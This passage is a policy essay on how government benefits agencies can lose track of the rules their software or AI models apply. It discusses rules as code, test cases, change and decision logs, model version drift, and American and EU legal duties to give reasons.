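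### What survives in the statute book

The old systems only partly support the idea that agencies lost rules through unrecorded changes. Colorado fits, because nobody had recorded which provision each coded rule came from. New Jersey's staff failed to document their changes but could still explain them to auditors. The IRS could read its code with effort, and Michigan's officials could have stated their rules at any time. In most of these cases, the missing records left the agency dependent on a few people, and it risked losing the rule when they left.

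The rules were also rarely all in one place. Some of California's were in macros that a small team maintained, and some of Colorado's were in clerks' workarounds. Someone who read only the invented agency's COBOL would not learn that clerks enter class 6 to avoid the deduction. A model trained on the agency's records would learn from the false entries along with the true ones.

A lawyer might reply that the rules that matter cannot disappear, because the statute and the manual survive. If the invented program were lost, staff could still work out the correct $350 from the statute. AI also makes it easier to rewrite a program from the legal text. The Beeck Center at Georgetown University found that language models can help turn benefits policy into code. The models did better when the policy's logic was simple and the prompt was detailed. People still had to review the results.

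This reply works for a benefit formula, but much of a benefits program is not a formula. In ChinaTalk's *State Capacity for the AI Era*, Jennifer Pahlka discusses 7,119 pages of regulations for New Jersey's unemployment insurance. Two teams that coded those pages from scratch would make different choices wherever the text was unclear. The statute barely defines a phrase such as "good faith effort", and the standard the agency has been applying exists only in its decisions. An agency that has underpaid people also needs to know the rule it actually applied to work out whom to repay. The statute does not show when the $12 deduction began or who was in class 7.

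### Replacing the model every year or two

A model can contain a rule that exists nowhere else. In the invented example, this happens once the model has learned the $12 deduction and the agency has deleted the COBOL. This matters only where agencies let models decide cases, which few seem to do yet.

Engineers noticed that machine learning systems resemble neglected software long before language models. Sculley, Davydov and colleagues (2014) warned in *Machine Learning* that a quick success with machine learning can bring "massive ongoing maintenance costs". One cause they listed was entanglement, where changing one part of a model affects the others. A programmer can delete line 400 of the invented program without affecting the division in line 100, but the parts of a trained model aren't separate in this way.

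*The Prompt Made Sense Last Year* (2026), a post on the software blog tianpan.co, argues that AI systems decay faster than code. A function written in 2021 still does what it did then, even if nobody remembers why, but a supplier's update to a model can silently break a prompt that used to work.

The same instability might help agencies keep track of their rules. COBOL programs lasted for decades partly because nothing forced anyone to look at them. If an agency has to change models every year or two, its staff have to keep asking what the model is supposed to do, and they may write the answer down.

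The record so far is not encouraging, since one state told GAO that it lacked proper documentation of its earlier modernization efforts. An agency can also replace a model without stating any rules, by training the new one on the old one's decisions and checking that the two mostly agree. Suppose each new version agrees with the one before on 99% of claims, and each changes a different, random 1%. After ten replacements, the share of claims decided as the first model would have decided them is:

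0.99^10 ≈ 90%

One claimant in ten would get a different result, although no single comparison had shown a change of more than 1% and no official had changed the policy.

In his lecture notes *Intellectual Debt in the Agent Era*, Neil Lawrence says he thinks monitoring and retraining can fix most problems with a single model, provided people understand what the decision is for. He worries more about whole systems, because engineers divide them into parts and nobody is responsible for understanding how the parts combine. In Michigan's fraud system, for example, averaging a worker's wages over a quarter was easy to explain, and so was sending a questionnaire. The harm came from letting the average trigger the questionnaire and then treating a failure to reply as fraud. An agency that used one model to read letters, another to weigh the evidence and a third to write the decision could make the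 same kind of mistake.

### Asking a model for its rule

A trained model's weights are much harder to read than COBOL, and no one ever wrote the rules in them. *Intellectual Debt* (Zittrain, 2022) uses its title as a term for relying on answers that nobody can explain, as doctors did with aspirin for most of a century. Somebody once understood each line of the IRS master file, so the agency could bring back retired employees to read it. An agency using a trained model has no such person to call, but it can ask the model ten thousand questions to see how it answers.

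In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in a setting close to training on past decisions. They invented 100 characters, each with random preferences about five features of some product, such as the ceiling height and floor area of a condo. They trained GPT-4o on 50 choices by each character without stating the preferences. Then, in separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it weighed each feature.

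The weights the model reported had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights inferred from its choices, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Further training on correct reports raised this to 0.74 for characters whose reports the model had not seen. Squaring these correlations shows that the reports accounted for about 29% of the variation in the inferred weights before the extra training and 55% after it. The reports were much more accurate than guessing, but still far too inaccurate for an agency to rely on as documentation.

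A model can also learn a policy before it can describe it. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the experiment with open models. Partway through training, the largest model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the preferences it was learning, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. With more training, the two figures rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. Two smaller models learned to make good choices, but their final reports tended to contradict those choices. An agency that stopped training as soon as the payments looked right could therefore have a model that misdescribes its own rule.

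One result suggests that models have an advantage over old documentation such as COBOL comments, which go out of date if programmers forget to update them when they change the code. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain which parts of their input had influenced them. When they combined this with other training that changed the models' behavior, the explanations changed to match, even though they hadn't updated the examples of good explanations.

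Papers disagree about how useful such explanations are. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that, for the best models, reading the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions of what a model would do. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model produces an explanation by the same process as its answer, without separate information about how it reached that answer. It also warns that asking for an explanation may change the decision. If so, an agency that asked for reasons only during an audit would be documenting a slightly different rule from the one it normally applies.

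Asking a model about its rules works least well for the reasons behind them. If a model was trained on payments, its training data doesn't include the memo that ordered the $12 deduction. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, advises software teams to record their reasons when they make decisions, because recovering them later is difficult and sometimes impossible. She also warns that documentation written by AI can make a team seem to understand its software when it doesn't.

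### Code that AI can read

AI has made old code so much easier to read that the precedent may be out of date. In June 2025, MITRE's *Legacy IT Modernization with AI* (2025) called language models' performance on government systems in old languages "unproven". But that spring, a consultant modernizing a European agency's pension system had told Insurance Journal (2025) that AI was like a "very wise old colleague who knows everything". By May 2026, a group had reproduced the behavior of a COBOL compiler in another language, writing 70,000 lines in three days, according to Fowler's *Fragments* (2026).

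This objection is strong where the rules are in code. It does not apply to rules in a model's weights, so it widens the difference between the two cases. An agency worried about losing its rules therefore has a better reason to have AI write a program than to have AI decide each claim.

The remaining worry about AI-written programs is that nobody at the agency will ever have understood them. For *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) asked 35 students, academics and developers to write one short Java program themselves and produce another by prompting an AI model. The researchers then planted errors in both programs. On average, participants found 11% more of the errors in the code they had written themselves and finished searching it 20% faster.

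That gap is real but modest, and it was measured on very small programs that the participants had just finished. It also matters less in a government agency, because programmers leave. Most of the people who read the IRS's assembly code in 2018 had not written it, so they would have had little of this advantage.

Teams may stop trying to understand their code. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes developers who find a bug in code they do not understand, hand it back to an AI to fix, and rerun the tests. According to the study, this works around their lack of understanding and makes them more dependent on AI. By the definition given earlier, though, an agency has not lost a rule if its staff can get a correct statement of it from an AI tool in an hour. The rule is lost if the tool is unavailable when they need it, or if it gives a wrong statement and they cannot tell.

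### Another CARES Act

Research on software teams supports the idea that lost understanding stays hidden. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) observes that engineers can inspect badly built code but can't see missing understanding until a task requires it. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) adds that people may mistake polished code for code that somebody understands. Storey taught a student team that moved quickly until week eight, when simple changes began to break things and nobody could explain the design.

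Benefits agencies usually had earlier warnings. County directors told Colorado before the launch that its system was not ready, and claimants and their lawyers found many of the wrong rules within months. Lawyers noticed Michigan's false fraud findings in an ordinary year. Many payments were late during the pandemic, the hardest test on record, but there is no documented case of a state paying late because it had forgotten a rule. A more accurate premise is that the loss can stay hidden from the people in charge until somebody challenges a decision or has to change a rule.

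Suppose Congress passed another CARES Act and the invented agency used a model. If the model's prompt included a manual of the agency's rules, an official could add a sentence about an extra $600 a week on the same day. Most of the work would be checking that the sentence did not interfere with other instructions. A model trained on past decisions could not have learned how to decide Pandemic Unemployment Assistance claims on March 27, 2020, because nobody had decided one yet. The agency would have had to write instructions, add a separate program, or have staff decide the first claims by hand.

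Withdrawing a policy can be harder than amending it. Coglianese and Lehr point out that people choose to use an automated system and can choose to stop, but *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) warns that reliance on AI can erode an institution's expertise and make the choice hard to reverse. By California's figures, an agency that turns off a model deciding 2,400 claims a day would need 100 experienced employees handling 24 claims a day each. If those employees have left and their replacements take six months to train, about 300,000 claims will be waiting when the new staff are ready.

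*AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) raises almost the opposite danger, that insiders may come to know the rule too well. Officials who can run cases through an AI system repeatedly may learn exactly what it will approve, and a later government could exploit that knowledge. So an agency might be unable to explain its rule to claimants even though a few insiders knew how to get round it.

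### Human caseworkers

When AI takes over a decision that people have always made, it should be compared with those people rather than with older software. For example, people have always judged whether a claimant had good cause to quit a job, and no agency could inspect the rule a referee applied. In *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) argue that government already relies on human "algorithms" that are at least as opaque as digital ones and are prone to tiredness, bad memory and prejudice. They want agencies to ask in each case whether the human or the digital algorithm works better.

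Their argument is strongest on testing. The test described earlier for a small bias against cannery workers requires about 2,800 invented claims. A referee who decided 24 a day would need 117 working days and would probably notice how many of the claims involved canneries. A model could decide them all in an afternoon, and earlier claims would not influence its decisions if each claim went into a separate conversation.

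People are better placed than a model to explain why a rule exists. The invented agency's retired supervisor was there when the deduction began and may remember what class 7 was for, while the model has only the payments. Such memories are imperfect, though, and Plunkett and colleagues say only that people can "sometimes" explain their own decisions accurately.

An office also tends to lose its staff's knowledge gradually. If 20 of 200 clerks leave each year, 180 remain to teach the newcomers what counts as a good faith effort. When a supplier withdraws a model, the agency loses the model's whole standard in one day, unless it has found a way to carry that standard over.

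An agency that replaces clerks with a model may therefore find it easier to discover the rules it actually applies, but may also be more likely to lose the reasons for them. If the model replaces COBOL code instead, the rules will become harder to read, and the reasons for them will usually have been missing already.

### Predictions that could fail

*A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (2026) proposes judging a decision system by whether its results stay lawful, explainable and adaptable after its designers have gone. Few agencies have models that decide cases, so nobody can apply that test yet. The software cases do suggest what should happen under each of the four arrangements:

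| How the agency uses AI | Strength of the analogy | Prediction | What would show it to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model writes a program, and the program decides | Weak | When auditors pick payments at random, staff can state the rule behind each one within a week | Auditors keep finding payments that nobody can explain |
| A model applies a manual in its prompt | Weak for amounts, strong for judgments | Urgent changes take days, but a new version of the model shifts judgments while the manual stays the same | Old and new versions decide the same judgment cases almost identically |
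| The agency trains a model on past decisions | Strong | Asked in court for its rule, the agency offers accuracy figures or sample explanations | The agency produces written rules that match the model on an outsider's unusual test cases |
| A model draws on accumulated corrections and memory | Strong | Staff cannot say which notes decided a claim | Staff name the notes, and removing them changes the result as expected |

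For AI-written programs, the analogy is weak only if somebody compares the code with the law. An agency that skipped this comparison would repeat Colorado's mistake, and the prediction in the first row would probably fail there. For the last row, Colorado's workarounds are a closer precedent than COBOL.

Approval rates can easily miss shifts in judgment. In a state with 100,000 claims a year, a new version of an AI model might refuse 3,500 claims that the old one would have approved, and approve 3,500 that it would have refused. The approval rate would stay the same, even though 7,000 people would have received a different decision.

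If Colorado and Michigan are a guide, the first serious case of an agency losing track of a rule in an AI model will come to light through an appeal, a lawsuit or a news report. If an agency could not carry out an emergency law because nobody could say what its model was doing, that would be evidence against this prediction and for the original argument.

The other prediction is that agencies which cut experienced staff after adopting a model will be slow to stop using it, even when they know it is wrong. One can test this by measuring how long an agency takes to turn off or correct the model after it first admits a fault. If agencies with few experienced staff left act as fast as those that kept theirs, the worry about taking a policy back is exaggerated.

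## Records that would keep an AI-run agency's rules recoverable

The invented agency could not explain its $12 deduction because nobody had written down the reason for it. If a model trained on old payments decided the claims, the agency might not be able to find the deduction either. Six kinds of record would help:

| Record | Loss it mainly prevents | What it would show about the $12 |
|---|---|---|
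| Rule text that a computer can run | Losing sight of the authorised rule | No section of the current law contains a deduction |
| Log of changes, with authority and reason | Losing the rationale | When the deduction began, who ordered it and why |
| Test cases with correct answers | Departing from the law unnoticed | A class 7 claimant who should get $350 gets $338 |
| Log of decisions | Being unable to find the people affected | Those who got $12 less all had class 7 employers |
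| Copy of the program or model, with its prompt | Losing the operative rule when the system is replaced | The $12 comes off after the floor and the cap |
| Sample of claims that people decide without the model | Losing staff who can state the rules | Staff who follow the statute reach $350 |

The other records would have revealed the deduction, but only the log of changes would have explained it. An agency that finds an odd rule while the people who introduced it still work there can ask them to explain it.

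### Statutes that a computer can run

**Rules as code** means publishing law or policy in a form that both people and computers can read and run. In Catala, a programming language that French researchers designed for this purpose, the programmer copies in an article of the law and writes the code for it directly underneath. A later article can override an earlier one as an exception, as often happens in statutes. The invented state's benefit formula might look like this (simplified, and not in real Catala syntax):

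```
Section 5(1). The weekly benefit is the wages of the best quarter divided by 26.
    base = high_quarter_wages / 26

Section 5(2). No weekly benefit shall be less than $100 or more than $500.
    weekly_benefit = min(500, max(100, base))
```

A programmer could still add the $12 deduction to this file, but a lawyer reading it would see that no law appears above that line of code.

In *Catala* (2021), Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko describe coding the whole French family benefits calculation this way. The rules came from 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders, and the code took about 1,500 lines, including the text of the law. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, notes that the results matched those of the official simulator. The work also exposed a rule missing from OpenFisca, an older and more widely used French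 system.

OpenFisca is an open-source engine for turning laws into programs that other software can call. Its users include a French national portal where people can look up their social rights, a Barcelona benefits simulator and independent researchers, according to Interoperable Europe, a European Commission site. *From Paris* describes how LexImpact, a small team inside France's National Assembly, uses OpenFisca to build simulators so that members can see what a tax amendment would do.

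Most of these users estimate or simulate benefits and taxes, while the agencies pay and collect with their own software. OpenFisca's version of a rule can therefore differ from the one that determines payments, and either version can be wrong. A rule text protects an agency only if the agency treats the text as official and checks payments against it. Getting officials to agree on this can be harder than writing the code. Digital Government Hub's *Project Snapshot* (2022) reports that Mes Aides, a French benefits simulator launched in 2014, became part of a broader platform in 2020 after disputes inside the government over authority.

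Other governments are trying the approach. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that New Zealand began its Better Rules program in 2018, that Denmark has required new legislation to be "digital-ready" since the same year, and that the French public finance administration has used Catala for parts of its tax law. Germany's federal, state and local governments plan a three-year trial called "Law as Code" from early 2027 (Hesse 2026, *Gesetze als Programmcode*).

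Rules as code works badly where the law requires judgment. In Germany, health insurers decide whether a hospital may keep performing certain procedures if it does fewer than a set threshold, and the test includes whether there are "justified substantial doubts". Bae found that the share of hospital sites below the threshold that could continue rose from 34% to 64% during the years studied, which no formula based on the threshold could have predicted. For a phrase such as "good faith effort", an agency can code the suggested three applications a week, but it will have to record the rest of its standard as worked examples.

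### Having a model write the rules

Coding a whole program's rules by hand is expensive. The IRS spent $16 million and more than two years on Direct File, its free tax-filing service, though that money covered much more than the rules. A language model could do some of the work, and the Beeck Center tested this with food stamps and Medicaid between June 2024 and February 2025. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* gives the full results.

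In one experiment, researchers gave GPT-4o the policy manuals for 12 state programs and asked it 19 questions about each. Reviewers scored the answers from 1 to 5. Average accuracy was above 4 for every manual, but average completeness never exceeded 3.2. No answer about Michigan's food stamps scored 4 or 5 for completeness. This pattern is worrying for code because a rule that leaves out an exception can look correct to anyone who doesn't know the exception.

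In another experiment, the team listed the rules it wanted for food stamps in Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas, and asked GPT-4o to fill in the values. From memory, GPT-4o got none of the income and asset limits right. When the researchers supplied relevant passages from the manuals, it got every value right in most categories. The team's collection was missing the passage it needed for Georgia's certification period, and GPT-4o filled in a wrong value instead of leaving a blank.

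The last experiment asked for a program to decide whether a food stamp applicant in Georgia had to register for work:

| Instructions to the model | Result |
|---|---|
| Short prompt | Program ran unreliably and gave wrong results |
| Detailed prompt with eight steps | Program ran better and was partly correct |
| Summary first, then an outline of the logic, then code | Program did not run |

The staged approach failed because each stage lost information. The summary included the requirement that people aged 51 to 59 register, but left out the exemptions for those who were medically unfit or caring for a child under six. The outline then exempted every caretaker, whoever they cared for.

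These results are a weak guide to what models can do now. The code experiment covered one rule in one state, with a 2024 model, and the team had no expert-written test cases from which to calculate an error rate. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, tested newer models on US tax returns for 2025. They compared models that filled in returns themselves with models that turned the tax forms and instructions into a program:

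| Model | Fills in the return itself | The same, with web search | Writes a program in one attempt | Revises the program after failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38% | 66% | 95% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 64% | 52.5% | 95% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 48% | 55% | 92.5% |

The figures are the share of returns with every checked line correct. *TaxCalcBench* (2025), the source of the returns in the final test, found in July 2025 that the best models calculated fewer than a third of them correctly. Models have improved greatly since then, but the programs they write and revise are still much more accurate than their own calculations. This is good evidence for having a model write a program to calculate tax or benefit amounts instead of deciding each case itself.

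The result is weaker evidence that an agency could turn a statute into code without lawyers. Tax forms divide the law into numbered steps for ordinary readers, so officials had already done much of the interpretation. The percentages also imply that the programs were tested on only about 40 returns, and a perfect score on 40 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 7%.

Checking that the code is valid is not enough either, because syntactically valid code can still subtract $12 from the wrong people. *Closing the Loop* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4.1 wrote syntactically valid Catala for French tax law 88.8% of the time, but that figure doesn't measure how often the code applied the law correctly.

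### Who writes the correct answers

A test case states the facts of a claim and the correct result, preferably with the legal reasoning. The agency runs all its cases whenever it changes a program, a prompt or a model. France's tax lawyers write such cases every year, and Merigoux and colleagues used them to check their reconstruction of the tax system. If a lawyer prepares ten cases a day, 500 cases take 50 working days, plus more time whenever the law changes.

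The bank can fail by leaving situations out. If it has no case with a class 7 employer, every test passes and the deduction stays hidden. Han and colleagues measured this kind of gap in the returns they used to repair programs. Those returns, at most two per form, exercised over 93% of the boxes on the forms but only 44% of the branches in the code. The larger test set exercised about 73% of the branches.

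The answers can also be wrong. When Han and colleagues compared 50 pieces of one model's code with the reference program, seven differed. Six of the differences were the model's mistakes. The seventh was an error in the reference program, which gave some widowed taxpayers a $400,000 benefit where the instructions specified $200,000.

A less visible problem arises if the same person writes a rule and the answers used to test it. Bae, who is not a lawyer, coded the rule for whether a Korean company counts as a small or medium-sized enterprise. The rule matched what listed companies had disclosed about themselves in 89% of 10,901 annual reports. Programs that Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote from the legal provisions matched Bae's rule 98.9% of the time, but matched the disclosures only 89.0% of the time. If the programs had been tested only against Bae's rule, they would have seemed nearly perfect.

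The companies' disclosures can't be treated as the correct legal answers, because companies can misread the law or copy last year's wording. In a sample of the disagreements, most seemed to come from facts the rule lacked, such as who owned the company. But the disclosures were independent of Bae's reading, so they could reveal doubtful parts of it. One provision had two plausible readings, which led to different results in 189 cases. The disclosures matched Bae's reading in 130 of them.

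An agency's past payments are independent of a new programmer's reading in the same way, but if the invented agency used its own payments as the correct answers, $338 would count as correct. It needs two sets of answers, one from lawyers who have read only the law and one from its past payments. The deduction would show up in the cases where the two sets disagree.

### Logging changes and decisions

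A useful entry in the invented agency's change log might have read: "July 1, 1983. Subtract $12 for employer class 7, after the floor and the cap. Authority: session laws of 1983, chapter 41. Reason: seasonal layoffs at canneries. Applies until repealed." Forty years later, a programmer could have checked within an hour whether chapter 41 was still in force.

The Korean rule shows why the entry should say when a change ends. A 2014 amendment let companies that had outgrown the new size limits keep their old status until March 31, 2018. The provision was in the amendment's closing articles, not its main text. Adding the provision to Bae's program, along with a limit on using a grace period more than once, raised agreement with the 2015 to 2017 disclosures from 83–86% to 89–90%. The official consolidated text still includes the provision years after it stopped having effect, so a person or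 model could easily apply it too late.

Writing these entries takes little time. At two hours each, entries for the 120 changes New Jersey made in eight months of 2020 would have taken 240 hours, or six weeks of one employee's time. But New Jersey already had a policy requiring documentation, so a policy alone is not enough. The system could block any change that lacks a citation and a reason. Staff in a hurry might then type "per management," so someone has to read a few entries each month.

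An agency that uses a model has to log edits to the prompt, new notes, retraining and supplier updates. The entry for a supplier's update will have a date but may cite no legal authority, because no official decided to change the rule. The agency should rerun its test cases whenever an entry cites no authority.

The log of decisions should record each claim's facts, the rule applied and the result. If an ordinary program calculates the benefit, it can also record that line 400 subtracted $12. For a model, the log also needs the version of the model and prompt, any notes the search returned, and the rule the model cited. The model may not have used the rule it cited, but an ordinary program can check by applying that rule to the recorded facts. If the model cites the statutory formula and pays $338, the program will get $350 and flag the claim.

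Storage would cost little. Even at 100 kilobytes of text per claim, 100,000 claims a year would take up only 10 gigabytes. Privacy is a bigger concern, because the letters people send with their claims can describe illnesses and family problems. An agency might keep the full letters for as long as people can appeal, and keep the wages, employer class and payment for much longer. That would preserve the evidence of the $12 but make it harder to reconstruct later what the agency had accepted as a good faith effort.

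### Keeping the model, and people who can do without it

Saving the prompt and the model's name does not preserve the rule. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, gave models rules with nested exceptions and repeated the tests a month later. GPT-5.4's accuracy on 58 insurance cases rose from 96.6% to 100% between March and April 2026, under the same name and with the same prompt. Claude Opus 4.6's error rate on another set fell from about 10% to 1.5%. The researchers work for Aethis, which sells a rules engine that competes with using models directly, and the insurance result changed by only two cases. Although both changes were improvements, a claimant who lost in March and would have won in April could not tell from the model's name that anything had changed.

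To keep the operative rule, the agency needs the weights, the exact prompt, the settings and the software that runs them. This is affordable with an open model, since 32 billion weights take up about 64 gigabytes at two bytes each. An agency that rents a commercial model would have to get the supplier to agree to keep the old version available or let a third party hold a copy. Any copy could still become useless if nobody has compatible hardware in thirty years. Even with a working copy, the agency could only run test cases and see the results, as with a compiled program whose source code is missing.

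Staff who decide some claims without the model can give reasons for their decisions and notice when payments differ from the statute. Suppose staff decide a random 1% of the agency's 100,000 claims a year before seeing the model's answers. If 2% of claimants are in class 7, the 1,000 sampled claims will include about 20 of them, and staff who follow the statute will disagree with the model about each one. The sample is much worse at finding rare rules. It would miss a rule that affects one claim in 10,000 about 90% of the time (0.9999^1,000).

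At California's rate of 24 claims a day per experienced employee, the sample would take one employee 42 working days a year. That would cost little, but it would preserve the knowledge of how to decide claims without keeping enough staff to decide them all by hand. An agency whose model decides 2,400 claims a day would give its staff 24 of them, enough work for one of the 100 employees it would need without the model. The agency could share the 24 among several people so that the skill does not depend on one of them. A budget office may still see this as paying people to do work that a computer has already done.

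### Giving reasons in American law

A notice to the class 7 claimant could read, "Your benefit is $338 because your employer is in class 7." This gives the reason for one decision, which she can use to check whether the agency has her employer's class right. A statement of the rule would give the whole formula, including the order of the steps, and let a lawyer or legislator see that the deduction can push someone below the legal minimum. The agency could send a thousand accurate notices to people with ordinary wages without revealing whether a class 7 claimant at the cap gets $488 or $500.

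The explanations that American law requires from agencies are mostly reasons for single decisions. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required officials who cut off welfare after a hearing to state their reasons and the evidence they relied on, although not in a full opinion. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal agencies, generally requires a brief statement of the grounds when an agency denies a written application. The Labor Department's standard for unemployment claims requires states to give claimants enough information to understand a decision and the reasons for it. An agency could try to satisfy these duties with a notice that cites section 5 and gives $338 as the result. The claimant would have to do the division herself to see that the result doesn't match section 5.

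The Freedom of Information Act comes closer to requiring federal agencies to state their rules. It requires them to publish general rules and policies that they have "formulated and adopted," and to make available staff manuals that affect the public. A manual in a model's prompt closely resembles a staff manual, so there is a good argument that the Act covers it. The duty is weakest for a deduction that a model learned from old payments, because nobody at the agency formulated or adopted it, and that kind of rule is also the hardest to find. States have their own public-records laws, and Texas was able to withhold the data model of its benefits system under its law.

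Guidance on AI does not close this gap. A White House budget office memorandum of April 2025, M-25-21, sets minimum practices for high-impact AI at federal agencies, including testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. These would help an agency notice that a model was paying the wrong amounts, but they do not include writing down the rule the model applies. They also do not bind a state unemployment agency.

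### The EU's logging and explanation duties

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring a log of decisions. It classes as high-risk the AI that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits. These systems must be able to record events automatically, and the supplier and the agency must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. The supplier must also describe the system's "general logic" in technical documents and keep those documents for ten years.

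These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as deciding benefits, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The Act would also entitle anyone seriously harmed by a decision to an explanation of the AI system's role and the decision's main elements. This right covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect before the postponed rules apply. Like the American duties, it concerns a decision about one person. Six months of logs may be enough for that person's appeal, but they would not show the start date of a deduction that began years earlier.

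The General Data Protection Regulation, an older EU law that already applies, entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind certain fully automated decisions about them. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that people must be told the procedure and principles actually applied, in a form they can understand. It suggested that telling someone how different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. For the class 7 claimant, this could mean telling her she would have received $350 if her employer had been in another class. The agency can find this out by running her claim under both classes, even if nobody there can state its rule.

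France goes further, because its Constitutional Council held in 2018 that an agency may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and validation. The agency must also be able to explain to the person, in detail, how the algorithm handled their case. The ruling seems to exclude a benefits model that learns from daily corrections without anyone approving the changes. It is less clear how the ruling applies to a model that stays fixed after training but whose rules nobody has written down.

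None of these laws clearly requires an agency to record why it adopted each rule its software or model applies. A regulation usually comes with published reasons, but a programmer's choice between two readings of a statute does not, nor does a deduction a model learned from old payments.
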